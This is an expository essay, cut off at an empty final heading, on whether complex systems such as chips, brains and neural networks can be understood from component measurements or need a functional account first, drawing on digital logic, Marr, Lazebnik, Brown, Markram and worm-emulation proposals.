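# Operating principles and component detail in reverse-engineering complex systems

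## What an operating principle is: transistors and bits as the example

Reverse-engineering means working out how a finished system does what it does. One influential claim is that investigators can interpret measurements of the parts only once they have a functional account of the whole, which describes what the system computes and by what steps, but not what it is made of. The usual example is a table of transistor voltages, which is only a list of numbers to a reader who does not know that the voltages represent bits.

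The claim matters most where nobody has the design. Neuroscientists are mapping and recording nervous systems on a growing scale, and artificial intelligence researchers can read every number inside a trained neural network. People in both fields disagree about how much they can learn from such component-level detail (measurements of individual parts and their connections). *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied neuroscience methods to a well-known computer chip, describes a popular belief among neuroscientists that their field mainly lacks data. Some people go further and think that complete measurement is enough, while others reject the choice between function and parts altogether. Defenders of the claim say that an operating principle is missing, meaning a rule in a few variables that describes how a system does its job and holds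 regardless of what the remaining physical detail does. A digital chip is the easiest place to see such a principle, because engineers put it there on purpose and wrote it down.

### From voltages to bits

For most purposes a transistor is a switch with no moving parts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017), a lecture from an undergraduate course on computer design, describes the kind used in modern chips. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can pass between two others, the source and the drain. In an n-channel transistor, current starts to flow once the gate voltage exceeds the source voltage by a threshold of around 0.5 V. The field from the gate pulls electrons into a thin layer of silicon, which becomes a conducting channel. At low drain voltages the channel behaves like a resistor, and at high ones it pinches off near the drain, after which the current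 barely rises. A circuit designer can ignore nearly all of this and treat an n-channel transistor as a switch that is on when the gate is high and off when it is low, and a p-channel transistor as the reverse.

Designers can ignore the physics and treat transistors as switches only if they follow certain rules, though. They use n-channel transistors only to connect a wire to ground, and p-channel transistors only to connect it to the power supply. A circuit that breaks these rules still conducts, but its output voltages degrade and the switch model becomes less reliable. So even at the lowest level, the simple description is true because designers arranged the parts to fit it.

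The same goes for bits. A companion lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), begins with a design that does not work. The brightness of each point in a picture is encoded as a voltage between 0 V and 1 V and sent through a chain of blocks, each of which either copies the voltage or inverts it. Every real block adds a small error, so a block meant to copy V outputs a slightly different voltage. That voltage is also valid, but for a slightly different picture, so no later block can detect or correct the mistake. The errors accumulate, and the picture comes out blurred.

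The remedy is to use voltage to represent only two values, 0 and 1, and to leave a gap between their voltage ranges. A block can then correct a slightly wrong input before passing it on. The gap, called the "forbidden zone", is needed because classifying a voltage very close to a single dividing line takes precise and expensive equipment. An output just below the forbidden zone can still drift into it when the wire picks up noise, so engineers hold outputs to tighter limits than inputs.

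Texas Instruments (1983) gives the numbers in its data sheet for the 7404, a chip that carries six inverters and runs on a 5 V supply:

| | Low (0) | High (1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip accepts as an input | 0.8 V or less | 2.0 V or more |
| What the chip delivers as an output | 0.4 V or less | 2.4 V or more |

The difference between the rows is the noise margin. A low output of 0.4 V can pick up another 0.4 V of interference and the next chip will still read it as a 0, and a high output of 2.4 V can lose 0.4 V and still be read as a 1. Purdue University lecture slides by Shelton (2015) list the same two margins for the 7404's whole chip family. The data sheet does not specify how the chip will read inputs between 0.8 V and 2.0 V.

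These limits let a circuit repair its own signals. If the input to one inverter is 0.7 V, a poor 0, the output is at least 2.4 V. If that output goes into a second inverter, the result is 0.4 V or less, a better 0 than the original. As an inverter's input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, its output has to fall from at least 2.4 V to at most 0.4 V. That is a drop of at least 2 V over 1.2 V of input, so somewhere in the forbidden zone the output must change faster than the input. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that nobody can build such a device from resistors, capacitors and inductors alone. Transistors make it possible because they amplify.

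### From an inverter to an adder

The simplest useful circuit is the inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The modern version uses two transistors whose gates share an input wire. An n-channel transistor connects the output to ground, and a p-channel transistor connects it to the supply. When the input is 0, only the p-channel transistor is on, so the output rises to the supply voltage. When the input is 1, only the n-channel transistor is on, so the output falls to 0 V.

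Two more transistors make a NAND gate, short for "not and". It has two n-channel switches in series between the output and ground, and two p-channel switches in parallel between the output and the supply. The path to ground is complete only if both inputs are 1, so the output is 0 in that case and 1 in the other three. The logician Henry Sheffer proved in 1913 that NAND gates alone are enough to build every other function of bits. For instance, connecting a NAND gate's two inputs together makes an inverter.

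One of the things to build is a one-bit adder. It takes three bits, A and B from the two numbers and a carry Cin from the column to the right, and it produces a sum bit S and a carry Cout for the column to the left. With "xor" for the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and AB for "A and B", the rules are

S = A xor B xor Cin

Cout = AB or Cin(A xor B)

The second rule can be written in more than one way. *Full-Adder*, a University of Central Oklahoma handout for a course on computer organization, defines the carry as 1 whenever A and B, A and Cin, or B and Cin are both 1. The two formulas correspond to different arrangements of gates but give the same carry for all eight combinations of inputs.

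A row of such adders, each handing its carry to the next, adds whole numbers. The example in Meyer (2015), in *Digital Logic*, a set of MIT lecture slides, is 39 + 28:

| Column | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (39) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (28) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum bit S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

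In the column for 8, A is 0, B is 1, and a carry arrives from the column for 4. A xor B is 1, so S is 1 xor 1, which is 0. AB is 0, but Cin(A xor B) is 1, so the column sends a carry to the column for 16. The last carry, out of the column for 32, counts as 64. The columns for 2 and 1 also have a sum bit of 1, so the total is 64 + 2 + 1 = 67.

That calculation uses no voltages. The two rules, together with passing the carry leftwards, are an operating principle in the sense above because they involve a handful of variables and give the right result for any circuit that stays within the voltage limits.

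### What the bits let a measurer ignore

Suppose an investigator puts probes on eight wires and reads each to the nearest millivolt over a range of 5 V. Each wire can show about 5,000 values, so the eight together have about 5,000⁸, or 4 × 10²⁹, joint states. If each wire is read as a bit, the eight have only 2⁸, or 256, joint states. Recording the millivolt readings takes about 98 bits, while the functional account uses 8.

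Some of the other 90 bits carry information that an engineer may care about, such as how warm the chip is, how heavily other components load each wire, or how one production run differed from the next, but none of this affects the sum. The probes could also, in principle, show readings that fall outside the 256 states. On each wire, 1,200 of the 5,000 values are inside the forbidden zone, so only about one in nine of the joint states has all eight wires at readable levels. A working chip passes through the rest as it changes from one value to another, and someone who samples at the wrong moment will measure one of those unreadable states.

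The 7404 also shows how much physical variety one rule can cover. Texas Instruments sells the inverter in three versions. On the data sheet's circuit diagrams, the standard version has four resistors per inverter, the low-power one has seven and the fast one has six, with few values in common. Their transistors are an older type than those in the MIT lecture and work by different physics. In all three versions, a high input gives a low output and a low input gives a high output, so the same two-line function table describes them all. But nobody could work out from that table that the standard inverter typically takes 8 to 12 nanoseconds to respond and the fast one about 3.

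### When a coarse-graining is valid

Replacing voltages with bits is an example of coarse-graining, a mapping that groups many detailed states into one. An electronics course from MIT OpenCourseWare (2007) calls this lumping signal values. People can group states in any way, but most groupings are useless, so there has to be a test for identifying the useful ones.

Let x be the detailed state of the system, here the voltage on the input wire. Let F be the detailed dynamics, the physics that takes an input voltage to the output voltage on which the circuit settles. Let f be the coarse-graining, which turns a voltage into a bit, and G the simple rule, which takes a bit to a bit. The coarse-graining is valid if

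f(F(x)) = G(f(x))

for every state x to which f assigns a value. On the left, the physics runs first and the observer reads off the bit afterwards. On the right, the observer reads the bit at the start, throws the voltage away and applies the simple rule. If both routes always end in the same place, the discarded detail was irrelevant to the rule.

For the 7404, f gives 0 for voltages up to 0.8 V and 1 for voltages from 2.0 V up, and G swaps 0 and 1. If the input is 0.3 V, the chip outputs at least 2.4 V, which f maps to 1. Applying f to the input first gives 0, which G turns into 1, so the two results agree. If the input is 0.7 V, the exact output voltage may differ, but it is still at least 2.4 V, so f maps it to 1, and G(f(0.7 V)) is also 1. G therefore gives the correct output bit for both inputs without using the 0.4 V difference between them. *The digital abstraction* (MIT OpenCourseWare,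 2009), a problem sheet from an earlier year of the computer-design course, states the same condition for an inverter in terms of voltages: any valid low input must produce a valid high output, and any valid high input must produce a valid low one.

Suppose an investigator chooses f badly, putting the dividing line between 0 and 1 at 0.5 V. Then 0.7 V and 3.4 V both count as 1, but the inverter turns 0.7 V into a high voltage and 3.4 V into a low one. The supposed state "1" therefore sometimes leads to 1 and sometimes to 0, and no rule G can describe it. The investigator would probably conclude that the chip was noisy, when the actual fault is the choice of dividing line.

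A coarse-graining can pass the test without being interesting. For example, an f that maps all voltages to a single state passes trivially. The test also leaves some freedom in what the states mean. The function table in the data sheet uses H and L for high and low, and treating high as 1 is only a convention. Under the opposite convention, the measurements are the same and an inverter is still an inverter, but the NAND gate becomes a NOR gate, because it now gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. The ambiguity disappears at the level of a one-bit adder, which is still a one-bit adder if 0 and 1 are swapped on every wire.

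The designers of a chip supply f. An investigator who has only voltages must find it, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about what that requires. Identifying the bits may be the easy part, because settled voltages on a digital chip fall into two clusters, and someone with no theory could notice this and draw a line between them. It is much harder to notice that six particular wires, taken in a particular order, stand for the number 39.

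### Three levels and four goals

Marr's three levels, a scheme from the study of vision, help separate the descriptions of the adder given so far. Jonas and Kording credit the scheme to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio in 1982. The computational level is the problem the system solves, which here is adding two numbers. The algorithmic level is how the system represents information and what it does with those representations. The adder represents numbers in binary and works from right to left, carrying as it goes. The implementation level is the transistors and their wiring. A functional account, in the sense used in the opening sentence, covers the first two levels.

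The levels are partly independent. Some adders compute their carries in advance to save time, which changes the algorithm but not the problem it solves. The three versions of the 7404 differ only in implementation. Knowing one level therefore does not necessarily mean knowing the others. Someone can know that a circuit adds without knowing how, or have the complete wiring without knowing that it adds.

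People who argue about whether a system is "understood" may also have different goals. One goal is to explain, in terms a person can follow, why particular inputs lead to a particular output, as the table for 39 + 28 does.

Another goal is to repair or modify the system. In a 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik took this ability as the mark of understanding. It is a good test, but how much the repairer must know depends on the size of the part they may replace. A technician who can swap a whole 7404 needs its function table and pin diagram. To repair a single inverter inside it, the technician would also need the resistor values.

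Prediction does not always require explanation. The eight-row table for a one-bit adder predicts its output perfectly but contains no steps. A table for adding two 32-bit numbers, however, would need 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 billion billion, while the two rules with the carry stay as short as before, so in practice prediction tends to depend on explanation. The rules don't cover what happens at an input of 1.4 V, at high temperature, or in the nanoseconds before the output settles. Predicting those things requires going back to the components.

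The fourth goal is to copy. Someone who knows how a single transistor behaves and has a chip's netlist, the complete list of its transistors and the connections between them, can simulate the chip without being able to explain how it works or even knowing what addition is. The result is an emulation, a working copy that reproduces the chip's behaviour by simulating its parts. An emulation of the 6502, a processor from early home computers, runs the original games. So people who say complete measurement is enough may not disagree with people who say it explains nothing, if the first group means that it is enough for copying.

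### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses and sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the combined input is strong enough. Synapses differ in strength, some excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it, and many change with experience. The complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them is its connectome, the counterpart of a netlist. The spike is at best a rough equivalent of the bit. Jonas and Kording warn that it only approximately describes what a cell does to its neighbours, since some signalling chemicals spread outside the synapses and a cell's input branches may also do computing. Neurons also behave partly at random and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, while the 6502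 has one type of transistor. No engineer imposed a forbidden zone on neurons, so how cleanly they can be coarse-grained is an open question.

An artificial neural network is a program built from simple numerical units that loosely resemble neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is the unit's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, but the activations change with every input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers exactly, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the network's behaviour from them. Some units act as logic gates when their inputs are bits. For example, a unit with two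 weights of 1, a constant of −1 and negative totals replaced by zero computes the AND function, returning 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But the same unit returns 0.6 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.7, and the rest of the network doesn't have to bring that number back to 0 or 1.

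## The view that an account of function must come first

No data sheet exists for a brain or a trained network, so investigators have to find useful coarse-grained descriptions themselves. Some scientists think they should determine the system's function before studying its parts.

The best-known statement of this view is in Marr's *Vision* (1982), which compares studying only neurons to understand perception with studying only feathers to understand bird flight. "It just cannot be done," Marr wrote. He added that the structure of feathers and the different shapes of wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. Someone who knows that a wing must push air downwards without much drag has a reason to measure a feather's stiffness and curvature and to ignore its colour. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) quotes Marr's comparison in support of its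 own case for studying behaviour before neurons.

Marr wanted an account of function to cover why a system computes what it does, and his example was a supermarket cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the cashier rings up the goods in a different order or splits them into two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr concluded that these four conditions define addition, so a person could learn what a cash register computes by thinking about shopping, without opening the machine. But a register that rolls over to zero after 9,999 also satisfies all four conditions, and it gives the wrong total for larger bills. To find out which kind of register it is, someone would have to test it with a bill above 9,999 or look inside.

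### The radio and the computer

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) took up the question out of frustration with his own field, the study of apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His colleagues were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. There were more than 23,000 papers on a single protein, p53, yet its function seemed to be getting more mysterious. An older colleague, David Papermaster, had warned him that every field reaches such a stage. Lazebnik called it a paradox that the more facts biologists learn, the less they understand the process they study.

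To find the cause, he imagined biologists using their usual methods on something that other people already understand, an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They know only that the box is supposed to play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the contents into families by shape and colour. They change the colours to see what happens. They remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and examine the ones that malfunction.

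A lucky researcher finds that the music stops when a certain wire is missing. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which researchers name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that also seems essential, and shows that some radios play well without the long one. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Lazebnik doesn't identify the parts, but the two objects are probably antennas and the switch probably changes the waveband.

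The biologists eventually have a catalogue of every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can repair a radio in which one part has visibly burnt out. But some components are tunable, and if several have drifted out of adjustment, their appearance and connections won't show it. Lazebnik thinks a trained repairman would fix such a radio because engineers have a better language. Their circuit diagrams follow fixed rules, so every engineer reads them the same way, and include quantities that engineers can use in calculations. A biologist's diagram puts a favourite protein in the middle and connects it to everything else with arrows. Lazebnik wanted biology students to be required to learn a formal language like the engineers'.

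Brown (2014) told a similar story about his own field in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. One neuroscientist measures voltages across a computer's motherboard and finds more activity around the processor during heavy computation. Others build a heat camera and discover that opening a file activates a network of parts, including the processor, memory and disk. Another collects a hundred computers that have suffered hammer blows, picks out those with faulty displays and finds that they all have damaged video cards. These findings are correct, and some are useful. For example, the researchers learn to diagnose broken disk controllers by comparing 25 computers that have them with 25 normal ones. After each discovery, Brown asks whether anyone has understood how the computer works, and he clearly thinks that nobody has.

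Both authors chose how their stories ended, so the stories are not evidence that the methods fail on real machines. Krakauer and colleagues, by contrast, could cite a real test, Jonas and Kording's experiment on a chip. The stories are more useful as illustrations of three arguments about which properties to measure, how to group the measurements and what the results mean.

### Selection: which properties to measure

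Any component has more measurable properties than anyone can record, and examining the component alone doesn't show which ones matter. A capacitor has a colour, weight, temperature, chemical composition and capacitance. An engineer's diagram gives only the capacitance, but for Lazebnik's biologists capacitance is one property among many, and colour is much easier to see.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, applies this reasoning to neurons by comparing them with MOSFETs, the kind of transistor in modern chips. A model needs dozens of obscure parameters to match everything an engineer can measure about a MOSFET, but it can treat the MOSFET as a switch if it only has to reproduce a digital chip's calculations. The switch model is completely wrong about how the transistor responds to heat, for example, but this error doesn't affect the calculations. Byrnes thinks that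 a neuron's contribution to the brain's algorithm is likewise a tiny fraction of its full complexity, and that nobody can identify this fraction by studying the neuron alone. If he is right, a claim that a neuron model is "90% accurate" means nothing until the model's builders say which behaviour they want it to capture.

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", made a related point in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Koene said that an investigator studying an unknown component of a digital chip would be interested in the 1s and 0s, and not necessarily in the heat. He thought that anyone who draws a box around a piece of brain must similarly choose which signals to treat as its inputs and outputs. The researchers with the heat camera in Brown's story chose the wrong signal, although it correlated with the right one.

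The choice of conditions matters as much as the choice of signal. Krakauer and colleagues describe research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they generate. For years, investigators typically applied distortions across the whole fish. But the fish treat these wide distortions as messages from other fish, while prey cause small, local ones. The investigators fully understood this only after they had tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and calculated the signals that would reach the brain. When they applied local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that they had missed in earlier recordings.

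An investigator can make some progress on selection without any account of function, by changing a property and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. Lazebnik's biologists did this with the colours of a radio's components and learned, correctly, that colour hardly matters. However, the number of possible tests grows quickly when changes have to be combined. A hundred components with ten properties each allow 1,000 single changes but 499,500 pairs of changes, and a radio with several badly tuned parts will recover only when someone changes the right combination. The investigator also has to decide which behaviour to watch, which already involves an opinion about what the system does.

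### Search: how to group the measurements

Suppose the investigator has chosen the right signal and is reading four wires as bits. The wires have 16 joint states, which a coarse-graining can sort into anything from one group to 16. The number of ways to sort n states into groups is the Bell number B(n), which follows from the rule

B(n + 1) = Σ C(n, k) B(k), summed over k from 0 to n, with B(0) = 1.

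To see why, pick any one of the n + 1 states. If k of the other n states are outside its group, there are C(n, k) ways to choose them and B(k) ways to group them among themselves. The numbers grow very fast:

| Wires | Joint states | Possible coarse-grainings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,480,142,147 |

Checking every coarse-graining in the last row at one per second would take about 332 years. Eight wires have 256 joint states, and the coarse-grainings with exactly two groups alone number about 6 × 10⁷⁶.

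A guess about function greatly shortens the search. Suppose the investigator suspects that the four wires carry two two-bit numbers and that the circuit adds them. The groups that matter are then the seven possible sums, from 0 to 6. If a high voltage means 1, the investigator only has to find which two wires carry the twos, and there are six possibilities. The guess has cut more than ten billion candidates to six, which the investigator can test against the circuit's output.

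The argument is weaker than these numbers make it seem, though, because nobody has to check the candidates one by one. A coarse-graining is valid only if the simple rule and the detailed physics agree, and investigators can test that without knowing what the circuit is for. Take a four-bit counter, which steps through its 16 states in a fixed cycle. In a valid coarse-graining, if two states share a group, the states that follow them must also share a group. Only five of the 10,480,142,147 coarse-grainings pass this test. Two are useless, because one puts all the states together and the other keeps every state separate. The other three track the lowest one, two or three bits of the count. Someone with a complete table of the counter's steps could find them by hand without knowing that the circuit counts.

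In other circuits the test does not help. While a four-bit memory is holding its value, every state leads to itself, so all 10,480,142,147 coarse-grainings pass, and the investigator has to look at whatever reads the memory to learn which one matters. The table of steps also needs a row for every state, or about a trillion rows for 40 wires. So the search argument is strongest for large systems and for parts whose meaning depends on the other parts that read them.

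### Interpretation: what a finding means

In another part of Brown's story, a neurophysiologist lowers an electrode into the processor, finds a "cell" that responds to some numbers and not to others, and concludes that the region represents numbers. The "cell" is a wire that carries a single bit of a number. In plain binary, the wire for the fours column is on for 4 to 7, 12 to 15, 20 to 23 and so on. A researcher who doesn't know binary and tests the numbers from 0 to 11 will report a cell that prefers 4 to 7, and the readings will support this, but someone who knows binary will interpret the same readings as the fours column of a binary number.

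Krakauer and colleagues think that neuroscientists made this kind of mistake with mirror neurons. These cells in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey performs an action with a goal and when it watches another individual do the same. Many researchers concluded that the cells allow a monkey to understand what the other individual intends, but the experiments did not include a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. Krakauer and colleagues argue that people have mistaken this interpretation of the firing for a result. They add that studies of patients do not support the interpretation.

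Krakauer and colleagues' more constructive example is the slow movement that people with Parkinson's disease develop when cells that produce dopamine die. Restoring dopamine partly reverses the slowness for a while, so the cause is fairly clear, but this doesn't explain why a shortage of dopamine should make people slow. Behavioural experiments in 2007 suggested that patients lacked an implicit motivation to move fast, because they seemed to weigh effort against accuracy in an unusual way. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of movement. When they suppressed these cells, the mice moved less vigorously. Without the work on patients, the same result could have been taken to mean that the cells drive the muscles. Krakauer and colleagues complain that verbs like "underlies" and "regulates" often obscure such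 gaps in papers, since saying that a circuit "is involved in" a behaviour only repeats that changing the circuit changes the behaviour.

This argument seems the hardest of the three to answer with more data of the same kind, because the competing interpretations all fit the same measurements. But it does not show that having just any account of function is better than having none. The mirror neuron researchers had an idea about function and, by Krakauer's own description, read it into the data.

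### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of this view holds that nobody can interpret component data without an account of what the whole system does, while the weak form holds only that such an account makes the work much easier. People who hold the view tend to move between the two. Marr's line about feathers expresses the strong form, but elsewhere in the same book he only advises "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, particularly before one knows what information the system needs to represent. He also accepted that such recordings can help to identify the representations. Krakauer and colleagues make the weaker claim when they write that "in most cases" researchers should study neural mechanisms after behaviour, but they also suggest that some successful explanations would have been hard or "perhaps impossible" to find without theories of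 behaviour. Krakauer was still defending the same order of work in April 2026, when Rutt interviewed him in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*.

Several counterexamples each refute the strong form of this view. Lazebnik's biologists can find a burnt component. Someone with no theory can spot the two clusters of voltages on a digital chip. The useful groupings of a four-bit counter follow from its table of steps. A defender might reply that anyone who recognizes two clusters or a cycle already has a small functional account. But if every successful grouping counts as a functional account, the strong form is true by definition and no longer implies anything about what to do first.

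A dispute about flocking birds shows how easily people confuse the two forms. Krakauer and colleagues argue that nobody could derive the rules of flocking, such as "steer towards the average heading of your neighbours", by observing or dissecting one bird or even several. A critic in Scientific American objects that simple models reproduce the patterns of a flock from elementary rules for individual birds. The critic is right that the rules apply to individuals, but they describe how each bird responds to its neighbours, and a researcher who had only ever seen caged birds would have had no reason to measure a neighbour's heading. This supports the weak form, because watching flocks helps a researcher decide what to measure. It does not show that tracking every bird in the air would have failed to reveal the rule.

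The weak form is a claim about effort, and the debate about emulating brains shows what it implies in practice. Koene used to emphasize that an emulation does not require anyone to understand the system, but in a later podcast interview he called this a bit naive. His reason was that researchers must validate a model of a human hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and they can't check that it works like a real one unless they know how a real one works. He still thought that they could copy a particular person's brain without understanding everything about that person.

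Byrnes agrees that understanding will come before emulation, but for a different reason. He expects finding the brain's algorithm to be much easier than reproducing all the mechanisms that carry it out. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he collects biological cases against blind copying and argues that the builders of a simulation do not know whether they have measured the right things until it reproduces the right behaviour. He would still have researchers map a human connectome first, use it to reverse-engineer the brain, and then go back for whatever the scan missed. So even someone who thinks understanding is indispensable may want a great deal of measurement first.

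### Tracing the circuit

One objection is that engineers repair radios by starting from the components, not from an account of the whole. Brown himself writes that an engineer traces the transistors, resistors and capacitors, draws the circuit diagram, and then understands the radio well enough to reproduce it. The radio, the favourite example of those who hold the function-first view, therefore seems to support their opponents.

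Engineers bring a lot of knowledge to the tracing. They know which properties belong on the diagram and, as Lazebnik points out, they recognize familiar modules such as amplifiers in devices they have never seen before, so tracing is not pure measurement. But their knowledge is of electronics in general, and they reach an account of this particular radio at the end.

The stories themselves suggest that a theory of parts matters more than an account of the whole. Lazebnik's biologists know from the start that the radio is supposed to play music, and Brown's neuroscientists know whether the computer is opening a file or doing arithmetic. Both groups have at least the beginning of what Marr called the computational level, but they fail because they do not know how such components work together. Lazebnik asks for a formal, quantitative language, which he expects would show biologists what they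 need to measure. Brown asks for a shared theory of how the elements of the brain form working units, and for training in mathematical modelling. Both want theory before more data, which is compatible with the selection argument, but neither asks for a finished account of the whole.

The objection is also weaker for systems whose modules nobody has learned to recognize. An engineer who opened a radio full of unfamiliar circuits could trace every connection and draw a correct diagram, but would not understand it. Neuroscientists have no library of standard modules like the one in an electronics textbook.

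### Designed radios and evolved cells

The other objection is that engineers designed the radio, while cells and brains evolved. Lazebnik expected this objection and dismissed it. To colleagues who thought cells too complex for engineering methods, he replied that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. He also thought that a system seems complex partly because the observer doesn't understand it, since the inside of his radio would overwhelm an average biologist but not an engineer. He compared the belief that cells are fundamentally different to the old belief that only a vital force in living things could produce organic chemicals, which collapsed when a chemist made urea from inorganic materials.

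An unsigned blog post, *Commentary on "Can a biologist fix a radio?"* (2016), raises a version of the objection that these replies do not answer. An engineer knows what a radio is for, because people built it for that purpose, and so can work out what it takes to turn radio waves into sound and look for parts that do it. Biologists know only that a cell's workings helped its ancestors survive, and have to guess at the rest. The post nevertheless agrees with Lazebnik that biology needs precise theories, because experimental findings cannot build on one another without them.

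If that is right, selection and interpretation are harder in biology than in electronics, and the recommended solution is less available. Krakauer and colleagues would reply that researchers can discover function by studying how animals behave in their natural surroundings, as happened with the electric fish. This works best when the behaviour has an obvious purpose, such as catching prey, and helps less with a single kind of cell deep in the brain.

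Evolution also raises a doubt about the comparison with a MOSFET. Chip designers keep a transistor's other properties from affecting the result, but natural selection could use any property of a neuron that happened to help, so the useful fraction may be larger than Byrnes expects. Koene saw some evidence on the other side in the 2014 interview. He said the brain makes itself more predictable by sending spikes in bursts and by having redundant groups of neurons carry the same pattern, which would let brain regions communicate reliably. He gave no figures for how much variation this removes.

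Scientists disagree about what even the best-studied parts of the brain are for. The 2016 post lists three proposals about vision: that it evolved to minimize the error between what an animal perceives and what is there, to learn the statistical patterns of natural scenes, or to predict what will appear next. A neuroscientist who starts from the first proposal will compare each cell's response with the actual scene, while one who starts from the third will look for cells that respond to surprises, even if both record from the same cells.

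## The view that complete measurement comes first or suffices

A neuroscientist who uses a theory of vision to decide which responses to look for can waste years of recording if the theory is wrong. Some researchers therefore think that their field should measure first and theorize afterwards. A separate claim is that a detailed enough description of the parts will let engineers build a working replica of a brain, even if nobody ever finds out how the brain works. Many people find both claims attractive, but they need separate arguments, because measurement might lead to good theories even if copying turned out to be impossible, and a copy might run perfectly without leading to any theory.

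### Markram's case for detail

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project to build detailed computer simulations of brain tissue. He told Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part One* that theoretical neuroscientists think they can understand a complex system only by simplifying it. He said they remove detail until an essence remains, and so dismiss, for example, how a phosphate molecule on one spot of one protein can help a neuron store a memory. Markram finds this attitude hard to understand.

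The theorists make the serious objection that Markram's kind of model has too many parameters. A modeller who can adjust enough numbers will match the recordings even if the model is wrong. Markram accepts this for simplified models whose parameters correspond to nothing in biology, but argues that modellers can't freely adjust a parameter they have measured, because it has to stay within the range found in real brains. He adds that biological parameters constrain one another. Each type of neuron uses roughly half of the 20,000 or so genes, and there are about 10⁶⁰¹⁸ ways to choose 10,000 genes from 20,000, yet the brain produces only a minuscule fraction of these combinations.

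His best example is a piece of neocortex the size of a pinhead, which contains around 55 types of neuron. Any type might connect to any other or to itself, so there are 3,025 (55²) possible types of connection. Neuroscientists had mapped about 20 of them in 40 years, each taking years and costing more than a million dollars. At that rate, the rest would take about 6,000 years. Markram's team analysed a few of the 20, found four rules about how neurons connect, and wrote an algorithm that wires up simulated neurons by those rules. They then checked its results against the mapped connections they had not used. The algorithm predicts that only about 2,000 of the 3,025 types can form, and that a column of rat neocortex contains about 40 million synapses.

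This argument gives a good reason to collect data but little support for collecting all of it. Markram's team started with less than 1% of the connection types and filled in the others from general rules, which they could check only against the rest of the original 20. Markram says that nobody has to measure everything before starting. The four rules are also a theory, although they describe how neurons connect rather than what the circuit achieves.

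### Stimulating every neuron in a worm

Another way to deal with gaps in the data is to choose an animal small enough to measure completely. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to do this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers can identify the same neuron in every worm, so they can pool measurements from thousands of animals. Kording, who worked with Jonas to test neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, is one of the proposal's many signatories.

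The proposal relies on the comparison with a chip that engineers simulate from its netlist. Biologists have had much of the worm's connectome since 1986, but they lack the neuron's equivalent of a transistor's response. Haspel and colleagues call this an input-output function, a rule that gives a neuron's output for any combination of inputs and internal state. Recording alone cannot supply it. If neurons A and B become active together, A may excite B, B may excite A, or a third neuron may drive both. An investigator has to stimulate A and see what B does.

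Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of producing a protein that activates the cell when light hits it. Most worms would have one, two or three such neurons, in random places. An automated system would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope and flash a light. The microscope would film the calcium in every neuron, a reasonable proxy for the neuron's activity, about ten times a second, and coloured markers would identify each neuron. One such system could process about 50,000 worms a year.

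They say that this is clearly enough to measure the effects of all pairwise stimulations, about 90,000 pairs, but it would provide little data on each pair. In a year, a given neuron would have the light-sensitive protein in about 333 of the 50,000 worms, so researchers could measure its individual effects well. But both neurons in a given pair would have it in only 50,000 × (1/150)², or about two, of the worms. All three neurons in a given trio would have it in about one worm every 67 years. Laboratories can run many set-ups in parallel, but no feasible number would cover all 2³⁰² combinations of neurons, so modellers would still have to assume that the effects of several inputs combine in some fairly simple way.

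Haspel and colleagues also chose what to measure before the first measurement. They treat a neuron as a device that computes an output from its inputs, regardless of its internal biophysics, and they measure calcium rather than, say, the hundreds of proteins that might also matter. These choices are sensible, but they are also assumptions about what neurons do.

Haspel and colleagues would judge the model by its behaviour. A group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, with parameters drawn from the range found in real ones, should react to any stimulation as a group of real worms does. The model should crawl, feed, defecate, lay eggs and mate. They leave learning off this basic list because it takes longer than the minutes-long recordings they have in mind.

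A model that passed would serve the goal of prediction. Haspel and colleagues expect explanation to follow, because researchers could run countless experiments on the simulation and then interpret its activity in terms of memory or decision-making. Nobody has yet simulated the worm's whole nervous system, and they say that suitable data was "the limiting factor all along".

### The microchip argument

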